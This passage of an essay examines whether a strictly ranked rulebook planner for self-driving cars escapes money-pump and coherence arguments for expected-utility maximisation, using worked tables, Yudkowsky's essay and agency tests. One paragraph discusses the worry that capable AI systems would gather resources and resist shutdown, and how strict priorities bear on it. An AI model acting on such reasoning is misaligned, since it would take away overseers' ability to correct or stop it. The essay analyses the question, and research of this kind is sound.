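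He concedes that the limit principle may be less plausible than the ordinary ban on paying for what one could have kept. His example of why the ordinary ban isn't enough is a ranking called Stochastic Leximin, which compares lotteries on their chances of the worst outcome, then of the next worst, and so on. It satisfies the other three axioms and violates continuity, yet no trader can force a sure loss on someone who follows it.

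In a footnote, Gustafsson also concedes that an infinite difference in preference may be exactly what would justify giving up so much for so little. He therefore finds the argument compelling only for agents that have no such differences, or none that rationality allows. This large exception covers the strict planner, whose designers meant a collision to outweigh any amount of comfort. The limit principle is also hardly a neutral test of their design, because it forbids accepting a fixed loss to remove a vanishingly small risk, and continuity itself requires nearly the same thing.

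His complaint that such preferences seem fanatical is more persuasive. An agent that prefers one outcome to another by an infinite amount will accept any finite loss for the slightest increase in its chance of getting the better outcome, as the planner does when it arrives a week late. This is a good reason not to build the planner, but it is an objection to the planner's priorities and doesn't show that they are self-defeating.

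### Tolerances between pairs of options

The planner with a tolerance of one percentage point can be exploited. When hard, moderate and light braking carry risks of 0%, 0.6% and 1.2%, it prefers moderate to hard, light to moderate, and hard to light. A trader can lead it around this cycle and charge for the last step.

| Trade | The planner gives up | The planner receives | Why it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
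| 1 | Hard braking | Moderate braking | The risks tie, and moderate braking is more comfortable |
| 2 | Moderate braking | Light braking | The risks tie, and light braking is more comfortable |
| 3 | Light braking | Hard braking and a minute's delay | The risk falls by 1.2 percentage points |

The planner ends up with the hard braking it started with, plus a delay. The trader could have asked for an hour's delay instead of a minute's, because collision risk ranks above delay and the difference in risk exceeds the tolerance. The trader can also repeat the cycle immediately.

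A planner with foresight avoids being exploited in this version. It knows that accepting light braking will lead to the third trade, so it stops at moderate braking, which it ranks above hard braking with a delay. Gustafsson responds by putting the delay in the first offer. The planner again starts with hard braking and knows about all three offers, but the sequence now ends as soon as it accepts one.

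| Offer | What the planner gets if it accepts | What happens if it refuses | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard braking and a minute's delay | It receives offer 2 | Accept |
| 2 | Light braking | It receives offer 3 | Accept |
| 3 | Moderate braking | It keeps hard braking with no delay | Accept |

The last column is found by working backwards from offer 3, where the planner would choose moderate braking over hard. At offer 2, it would therefore choose light braking over moderate. At offer 1, refusing to pay would therefore lead to light braking, which is 1.2 percentage points riskier, so the planner pays. It could have kept hard braking for free by refusing all three offers. Foresight doesn't prevent the payment, because the planner correctly predicts that it would not refuse all three.

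The same offers exploit a planner that measures slack from the best available option, because each offer gives the planner only two options to compare.

### Unranked rules

A rulebook that leaves some rules unranked has no cycles either, but a planner that follows it can still end up with a worse option than it started with. Suppose the planner uses the earlier rulebook, which doesn't rank traffic law against comfort. It starts with a swerve that puts the car over the solid line for 2 seconds and scores 3.5 for discomfort. A trader offers a gentle pass that puts the car over the line for 4 seconds and scores 1. Neither option ranks above the other, so the rulebook allows the trade. The trader then offers a rougher swerve, with 2 seconds over the line and a discomfort score of 4. The rulebook doesn't rank this against the gentle pass, so it allows this trade too. The planner now has the same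 time over the line as it started with, but more discomfort.

A defender of the rulebook can reply that it allows these trades but does not require them. The planner might stop after the first one, in which case the trader would gain nothing. Gustafsson accepts this and adds that a planner with foresight should refuse the first trade, because accepting could lead to something worse than what the planner already has but not to anything better.

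But he shows that a trader can exploit this caution. In his next pump, the planner starts with a swerve that scores 3 for discomfort. All the swerves below spend 2 seconds over the line, and all the gentle passes spend 4.

| Offer | What the planner gets if it accepts | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swerve with discomfort of 3.5 | It receives offer 2 |
| 2 | Swerve with discomfort of 4 | It receives offer 3 |
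| 3 | Gentle pass with discomfort of 1 | It receives offer 4 |
| 4 | Gentle pass with discomfort of 1.5 | It keeps the swerve with discomfort of 3 |

At offer 4, the planner might choose either option, because the rulebook doesn't rank them. Refusing offer 3 could therefore lead to the rougher gentle pass and couldn't lead to anything better than the smoother one, so a cautious planner would accept offer 3. At offer 2, it would then choose between the roughest swerve and the smoother gentle pass, and it might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore lead to the roughest swerve and couldn't lead to anything ranked above what offer 1 provides. The cautious planner therefore accepts offer 1 and ends up with the swerve it already had, but with half a point more discomfort.

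Another defence is to give the planner a memory, so that it never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. This defeats both pumps. Gustafsson objects that an option the agent has turned down is a sunk cost, and that a rational choice depends only on what is still available. His objection seems weaker for a planner than for a person, because a designer can simply program the memory rule, and the rule never makes the planner take an option it ranks below another available one. However, the planner has to store the options it turned down, and it may treat identical traffic differently depending on what they were.

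Ranking the remaining rules before the drive begins is simpler. This keeps all the rulebook's preferences, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* adds that the best option under the complete order is also optimal under the original. If traffic law ranks above comfort, the planner rejects the gentle pass immediately, and both pumps fail. If comfort ranks higher, the planner takes the gentle pass and does not switch back.

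The order has to stay the same throughout the drive. If the planner settles unranked pairs afresh in each cycle, it might put comfort first in one cycle and swap the swerve for the gentle pass, then put traffic law first in the next and swap the gentle pass for a rougher swerve than the original. This repeats the original pump, and a random tie-break could produce it without any trader.

### Thresholds and plans that reverse

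Wongpiromsarn proves that rulebooks with thresholds have no cycles, and presents this as a guarantee of consistency. The absence of cycles rules out the money pump for tolerances, but a trader can still exploit the planner by using chance events, because thresholds violate the independence axiom.

In the earlier lorry example, the risk limit is 1%. The plan to take the comfortable option has a total risk of 1.15% and the plan to take the uncomfortable one has a total risk of 0.9%, so the planner initially chooses the uncomfortable option. If the lorry then stays put, both options are within the limit and the planner switches to the comfortable one, even though its original plan already allowed for the lorry staying put.

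A trader can exploit this predictable change of mind. Before the lorry moves, the trader offers to lock in the uncomfortable option in return for a minute's delay. A planner with foresight knows that if it refuses, it will later switch and its total risk will be 1.15%, over the limit. It accepts so that the risk stays at 0.9%. The car then arrives a minute later than it would have if the planner had followed its original plan, whether or not the lorry pulls out. This is Gustafsson's pump for independence, and it meets his full standard because the loss is certain.

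A planner without foresight can suffer a sure loss even when there is no trader to exploit it. *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems* (Osogami and Morimura, 2012) gives an example in which a traveller must choose between a main junction and a side junction before knowing whether traffic is normal (80% probability) or busy. The traveller learns which it is on reaching either junction, and can double back from the side junction to the main one.

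| Route | Minutes in normal traffic | Minutes in busy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Main junction | 60 | 120 |
| Side junction, then main junction | 65 | 125 |
| Side junction only | 70 | 80 (80% chance) or 160 (20% chance) |

The traveller minimises the expected time but also limits the risk of a long delay. The measure of risk for a travel time X is

(1/γ) ln E[exp(γX)],

with γ set to 0.1. This measure gives long delays much more weight than an average does, and it must not exceed 130 minutes. The best plan at the start is to go to the side junction, double back if traffic is normal and carry on if it is busy. The expected time is 71.2 minutes, slightly better than the 72 minutes for the main junction, and the risk is 127.8.

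Suppose the traveller reaches the side junction, finds the traffic busy and solves the problem again. Carrying on now has a risk of 143.9, which is over the limit, so the traveller doubles back and takes 125 minutes. In normal traffic, the traveller doubles back as planned and takes 65 minutes. Either way, the trip takes five minutes longer than going through the main junction from the start. The limit here is on travel time, but a limit on collision risk can make a planner change its plan in the same way.

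Osogami and Morimura show that a constraint avoids such reversals if any plan that satisfies it now will still satisfy it later, whatever happens in between. A cap on the longest possible travel time has this property. A cap on the severity of the worst possible collision would also have this property, but such a cap would be nearly useless because almost any trajectory on a public road could end in a serious crash.

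Another solution is to track how much of the risk allowance the plan has already used. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) derives a quantity called "risk-to-go", which gives a policy that stays optimal when the planner solves the problem again later. A simple allowance could work like this in the lorry example. There is an even chance that the lorry pulls out and leaves the car with a 1.8% risk, which uses 0.9 of the one percentage point allowed. That leaves 0.1 points for the case in which the lorry stays put, which also has a probability of one half, so the risk limit in that case is 0.2%. The comfortable option has a risk of 0.5%, so the planner keeps to the uncomfortable one. The drawback is that two cars in identical traffic may brake differently because one of them had earlier faced a danger that never materialised.

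Setting the limit very low doesn't remove the problem. A planner that ignores every collision risk below one in a billion still treats very small probabilities as zero, a policy some philosophers recommend for gambles with tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that this policy violates independence and continuity and can be exploited by money pumps. She concludes that the money pump for independence makes the policy less plausible.

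### One best policy for every starting point

Replanning is harmless if the policy that is best at the start is still best from every state the car might reach. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this holds for strictly ranked rewards, but it can fail when there are constraints.

Their theorem as stated doesn't cover the safety model they develop earlier in the same paper. The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 for every entry in the list of rewards, including safety, but in that model, which has a single unsafe outcome, the factor for safety is exactly 1. It must be 1 because the safety entry is minus the probability that a disaster ever happens, and discounting it would make a crash in ten minutes count for less than a crash now.

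The conclusion still holds for that model if there are finitely many states and actions and the second entry is discounted, but it needs a separate argument. Let m(s) be the lowest achievable probability of disaster from state s, with m equal to 1 once a disaster has happened. An action in state s is safe enough if the average of m after taking it is still m(s). If a policy starts from s and uses only safe enough actions, the average of m is still m(s) after any number of steps, so the probability that a disaster has happened by then is at most m(s). The policy therefore achieves the lowest possible risk. A policy that takes any other action in some state has a higher risk from that state.

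The safest policies are therefore exactly those that use only safe enough actions. They all have the same probability of disaster from any given state, so they can differ only in the second entry. Choosing among them is an ordinary problem with discounted rewards, which has a single policy that is best from every starting state.

A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead doesn't need discounting, because it can work backwards from the end of its horizon. Its best policy may then depend on how much time is left. But the horizon moves forward in every cycle, which adds new events and changes the problem. Even a planner with strictly ranked rules may then abandon a plan it has partly carried out, so that the earlier steps are wasted. For example, it may move out to overtake and then drop back, causing discomfort for no benefit. Strict priority doesn't cause this, since a planner with a weighted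 score and the same short horizon can do it too.

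## Judging what the planner shows about coherence arguments

A planner that ranks every rule and compares expected violations has no ordinary utility function, yet no series of trades can force a sure loss on it. Coherence arguments seem to rule out that combination, so the planner is a counterexample to their most general form. How much this matters depends on what people want to conclude about AI and on whether a planner is an agent.

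### Where the argument needs continuity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, set out a widely used version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The essay asks how an agent must choose if it is to avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies that some other available one beats by the agent's own standards. Its argument has five steps:

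1. An agent with circular preferences may pay to end up where it started, so its preferences must form a consistent order.
2. An agent that trades goods at inconsistent rates may end up with less of one good and no more of any other, so its rates must be consistent.
3. Consistent rates make it possible to price everything in one common unit, which gives each outcome a number, its utility.
4. An agent that treats uncertain outcomes inconsistently can also lose for nothing, so it must weight utilities by probabilities and pick the option with the highest total.
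5. A sufficiently advanced AI will not visibly defeat itself in any of these ways, so to us it will look like an expected-utility maximiser.

The essay illustrates the second step with Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three fewer apples than if she had refused every trade. The essay illustrates the fourth step with a version of the Allais paradox in which someone pays a penny to switch gambles before a coin toss and another penny to switch back afterwards.

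The essay never mentions continuity, but the third step depends on it. In one example, a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million to spend on saving lives. The essay argues that Robert must put a consistent relative value on 10-year-olds and 70-year-olds. Otherwise, he could rearrange his spending to save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other.

Suppose that Robert ranks saving children strictly above saving adults. He saves as many children as the budget allows, and then as many adults as he can without losing a child. He wastes nothing, because no other allocation would save more children, and any that saved more adults would save fewer children. Yet he would not give up one child for any number of adults. The essay does not account for this possibility. The strict planner is in the same position, with avoiding collisions in place of saving children and comfort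 in place of saving adults.

A defender could reply that the essay claims only that an observer can view Robert as having consistent values. His list of options is finite, so some finite rate will fit his decisions. If he never gives up more than 1,000 adults to save one child, an observer can suppose that he values a child as much as 1,001 adults. Likewise, a large enough weight on collisions reproduces every choice in a finite record of the strict planner's driving. The third step therefore holds for what an agent has done. It doesn't hold for everything an agent would do, because the planner would also brake for risks smaller than any it has met so far, and no finite weight fits all of those choices.

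### Whether strict priority is just a limiting case

Readers of the essay have asked whether any argument in its style excludes strict priorities. A common answer is that none does, because strict priorities are a limiting case of ordinary utilities. If an agent has utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, in order of priority, they can be combined into

uₐ = u₁ + u₂/a + u₃/a² + …

As a grows, the preferences that uₐ gives approach the strict ranking. Each pair of options ends up in the right order once a is large enough, but no single value of a works for every pair. The same is true of the growing weights that Penlington and colleagues use.

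This answer is correct, and it explains why money pumps can't establish continuity. For any finite set of comparisons, uₐ agrees with the strict planner once a is large enough, and a money pump with finitely many offers and chance events involves only finitely many comparisons. A pump that exploited the strict planner would therefore also exploit some ordinary expected-utility maximiser, which is impossible. Transitivity and independence carry over to the limit for the same reason, since a violation of either involves only two or three comparisons. A violation of continuity involves infinitely many, one for each probability, so it can appear in the limit even though every uₐ satisfies the axiom.

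Others think that strict priorities are possible but make no practical difference, because the lower entries matter only when the top entries tie exactly, which almost never happens in a noisy world. This is true of collision risk on public roads, as shown in earlier sections, but not of every rule. The argument depends on scores being spread smoothly, but many violation scores are exactly zero, because every outcome that satisfies a rule gets that score.

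Such ties are common when a planner forecasts a single future, and some remain when the forecast is uncertain. A trajectory that keeps the car in its lane spends zero seconds over the line whatever other drivers do, so all such trajectories tie on lane keeping. But the rules ranked below lane keeping can affect the choice only if the trajectories also tie on the collision rule, which under uncertainty usually requires a threshold. The reply is therefore right about a planner that puts expected collisions first and accepts no risk, but wrong about one with a threshold, though that planner no longer satisfies independence.

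Another suggestion is that an agent with strict priorities would want to drop all but the first, because comparing options on the others takes effort. A planner doesn't redesign itself, but its engineers can use its ranking to compare designs. Suppose scoring comfort takes one millisecond of each planning cycle, and using that millisecond for further search would lower the collision risk by one in a trillion. A design without the comfort rule would then rank higher.

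This result is awkward for anyone who wants both strict priority and a comfortable ride. The result doesn't follow if extra search has no value for the top rule, as when the planner has already found a trajectory within a risk threshold. In Wongpiromsarn's merging test, the starting trajectory already met the collision threshold, so the planner could use its time on the other rules.

### The missing theorem

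Critics also object more broadly that no theorem supports the coherence argument as a whole. The argument needs a theorem stating that any agent without a utility function is liable to choose dominated strategies. Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems* uses the term for two quite different types of result. The first type shows that an agent without a consistent ordering must be using dominated strategies. The second shows that if decisions or beliefs have certain properties, some mathematical structure represents them, and it need not involve any penalty for lacking those properties.

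| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not exclude the strict planner |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | A ranking of lotteries has a utility function if and only if it satisfies the four axioms | It assumes continuity and attaches no penalty to violating it |
| Savage's theorem | Much the same, but the agent's preferences also determine its probabilities | Its axioms include a form of continuity |
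| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | The planner uses ordinary probabilities |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns beliefs, not preferences |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Roughly, any undominated policy for acting on observations maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities | It starts from a single number for how well each action does in each situation |

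Wald's theorem matters most here, because Yudkowsky's essay calls it the real argument for expected utility. Unlike the others, it links dominated strategies directly to maximising expected utility. But a strict planner gives each action in each situation a list of scores, so the theorem doesn't apply until someone turns the list into one number. Whether that is possible is the question in dispute. Even a number that ranks known outcomes correctly may not be enough, as averaging the packed scores in the breakdown example showed.

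Defenders reply that plain-English summaries of theorems always leave out some assumptions, and that it is easy to prove a theorem linking exploitation to preferences. Suppose that for any two states of the world, an agent would pay some amount of money to move from one to the other, where a negative amount means it would demand payment. Suppose also that no series of moves that returns the agent to its starting state loses it money overall. If the agent would pay to move from state 1 to state 2, and from state 2 to state 3, then it must demand payment to move from state 3 back to state 1, because otherwise it would lose money on the round trip.

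The proof is sound, but it rules out only cycles, and its assumptions are strong. Giving every move a price assumes completeness. Making every price finite also excludes the strict planner from the start, because the planner would accept any delay to remove a risk of collision. Measuring prices in collision risk instead of money wouldn't help, since the planner would refuse any added risk, whatever the gain in comfort.

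Most of the debate has been about completeness. Critics argue that the memory rule from the previous section protects an agent with unranked options from every money pump for completeness. Some defenders accept that completeness is an extra assumption and dispute only whether leaving it unstated is a serious error. The fully ranked planner is a simpler counterexample because it avoids exploitation without a memory rule. It satisfies completeness but has no real-valued utility function.

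### How much is lost without continuity

The counterexample is narrow. By Hausner's theorem, the strict planner still maximises expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers instead of a single number. Anyone who knows the lists and the probabilities can work out which of two trajectories the planner ranks higher.

Losing completeness is a bigger departure, because the rulebook that leaves traffic law and comfort unranked doesn't determine whether the car takes the swerve or the gentle pass. Predicting the choice requires knowing something beyond the planner's preferences, such as how its software chooses between options the rulebook leaves unranked.

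This difference affects the conclusions people draw about AI. A common worry is that a capable system with almost any goal would gather resources and resist being shut down, because both would help it reach the goal. Giving up continuity does not remove this worry and may make it worse. An agent whose first priority is to minimise the chance of some disaster would sacrifice everything lower in its ranking to reduce that chance by one in a billion, whereas an agent with finite weights would stop at some point. Strict priority makes such a system safer only if its designers put the right priority first, as in the two-layer utility that researchers have proposed for the shutdown problem. By contrast, an agent with incomplete preferences might have no preference between being shut down and staying on, and so no reason to give anything up for either.

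Someone predicting an AI system's behavior can also keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. With a large enough finite penalty for collisions, an ordinary utility function correctly predicts the strict planner's choices except where the differences in risk are extremely small, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The planner therefore disproves the claim that avoiding exploitation requires a real-valued utility, but it is little evidence against the weaker claim that expected utility is a useful model of capable agents.

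### Whether development pressure favours the axioms

The coherence argument ends with the prediction that the pressure to make AI systems capable will remove self-defeating behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a modest version of this, in which AI systems are under pressure to become coherent but may not become so.

That pressure may be weak, because a money pump does harm only if someone, or some run of events, presents the right offers in the right order. Successful organisations survive with preferences that a trader could exploit in theory. If a company's three directors rank options X, Y and Z as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote, presumably because such cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

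Satisfying the axioms also gives little protection against exploitation that doesn't rely on a series of trades. Someone can hold up a strict planner just by standing at the kerb and looking ready to cross. The same trick works on a planner with a weighted score if its collision weight is high, even though that planner satisfies all four axioms.

The pressure to change planners has mostly come from practical problems. Strict rankings can make a car slow, uncomfortable or too sensitive to tiny differences, and several researchers have loosened them for these reasons. But two of the usual changes, slack and thresholds, expose the planner to money pumps that strict priority avoids. These are research systems, and a company might eventually notice and fix such problems. Still, these changes show that trying to make a system more useful can move it away from the axioms.

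### Whether the planner is an agent

A planner may seem too limited to be evidence about agents of any kind. It plans only a few seconds ahead and replans many times a second. It also has no way to favour keeping its current ranking of rules, because none of the trajectories it compares affects whether engineers change that ranking. If they swap two rules, the planner follows the new order.

Some definitions still count it as an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. Wongpiromsarn's pedestrian planner meets this informal test, because it would no longer rank gentle slowing below holding speed if slowing didn't encourage people to step out. PDM-Closed meets the test only in part. Its choices depend on how the car responds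 to steering and braking, but it assumes that other road users keep their current velocity whatever the car does.

Having a utility function doesn't help decide the matter, because every behaviour maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this fact to argue that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. For any policy, we can set the utility of an action to 1 if the policy would choose it after the events so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy then maximises utility at every step. This works for both a robot that only twitches and the strict planner.

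That is consistent with the result that no utility function represents the planner's ranking, because the ranking compares lotteries over outcomes that the rules score, such as impacts and seconds over the line. Shah's construction instead gives utility to the act of choosing whatever the planner would choose. The resulting function fits the planner's behaviour perfectly but can't predict any of it, because writing it down requires knowing every choice in advance.

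*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but proposes a test that makes it meaningful again to ask whether a system is goal-directed. Under this test, a system is goal-directed if the program for predicting its behaviour is shorter when it describes the system as a maximiser than when it describes the system's mechanism. Shah's construction fails because its utility function is at least as complicated as the policy.

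Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned a similar idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent chooses outputs that serve some goal. If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

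where M_g is the average probability of the behaviour across all the goals under consideration, and M_d is the average across all the devices. Both averages can give more weight to simpler descriptions.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device picked its next move from its last move and what was directly in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

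| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The gap of 6.85 in the second row means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The third row shows that a system can count as an agent while pursuing its goal quite badly. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent explanation fit this movement far better than the alternative if it allowed for an occasional change of goal, but worse if it didn't. A planner can therefore replan frequently and still count as an agent, particularly since its rules stay the same from one cycle to the next.

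Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case because the descriptions "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a clearer case. It can play well without any search, and a description of it as trying to win is far shorter than a list of its weights.

A hand-written planner such as PDM-Closed is closer to the thermostat. Its mechanism is already easy to describe, and a description in terms of goals would be little shorter, because it would need the same scoring rule. A learned planner such as CLOVER is more like AlphaGo's network if it drives well, because "avoid collisions, stay on the road and make progress" would then predict most of its behaviour and be far shorter than a list of its weights.

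The method could show that the planner is usefully described as having goals, but not whether those goals are strictly ranked. The goals it considers are ordinary utility functions, and one with a large enough collision penalty would fit any finite record of a strict planner's choices.

### Written objectives and inferred utilities

The planner's strict priority is visible only because engineers wrote it down. Coherence arguments are usually about the utility an observer infers from an agent's choices, which can differ a great deal from what the engineers wrote, even in a simple system.

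Suppose a planner ranks avoiding collisions strictly above avoiding delay and estimates risk by simulating 100 random futures. It can hold its speed, at some risk of a collision, or brake to a stop at no risk. It brakes whenever at least one simulated future contains a collision, so if the true risk is p, it brakes with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That probability reaches one half when p is about 0.7%. An observer who took this as the point of indifference would infer that the planner treats a collision as about 145 times as bad as a needless stop.

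If a new computer lets the planner simulate 10,000 futures, it brakes half the time at a risk of about 0.007%, and the inferred figure rises to about 14,400. The written ranking hasn't changed, and neither figure appears in it. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and think a planner is strict when it actually uses a weighted score with an enormous collision penalty, because the difference shows only when the risk is small enough.

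The planner shows that engineers can build a system that follows a strict ranking and is immune to money pumps. It is poor evidence about which preferences would emerge in a system that nobody gave an explicit ranking, and coherence arguments about advanced AI mainly concern such systems.

Experiments on today's AI models cannot fully close that gap. Researchers can test for incoherent preferences by asking a language model to choose between pairs of options. A few stable answers can reveal a cycle or an Allais reversal, but no finite set of choices can reveal a violation of continuity. If a model refuses to risk a disaster for a small gain at odds of one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion, it may have a strict priority, or it may just consider the disaster more than a billion times as bad as the gain is good. Accepting the gamble at any of these odds would show that the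 model doesn't rank avoiding that disaster strictly above that gain. A utility function that fits all of a model's recorded answers is therefore no evidence that the model satisfies continuity, since some utility function would fit a strict planner's answers equally well.
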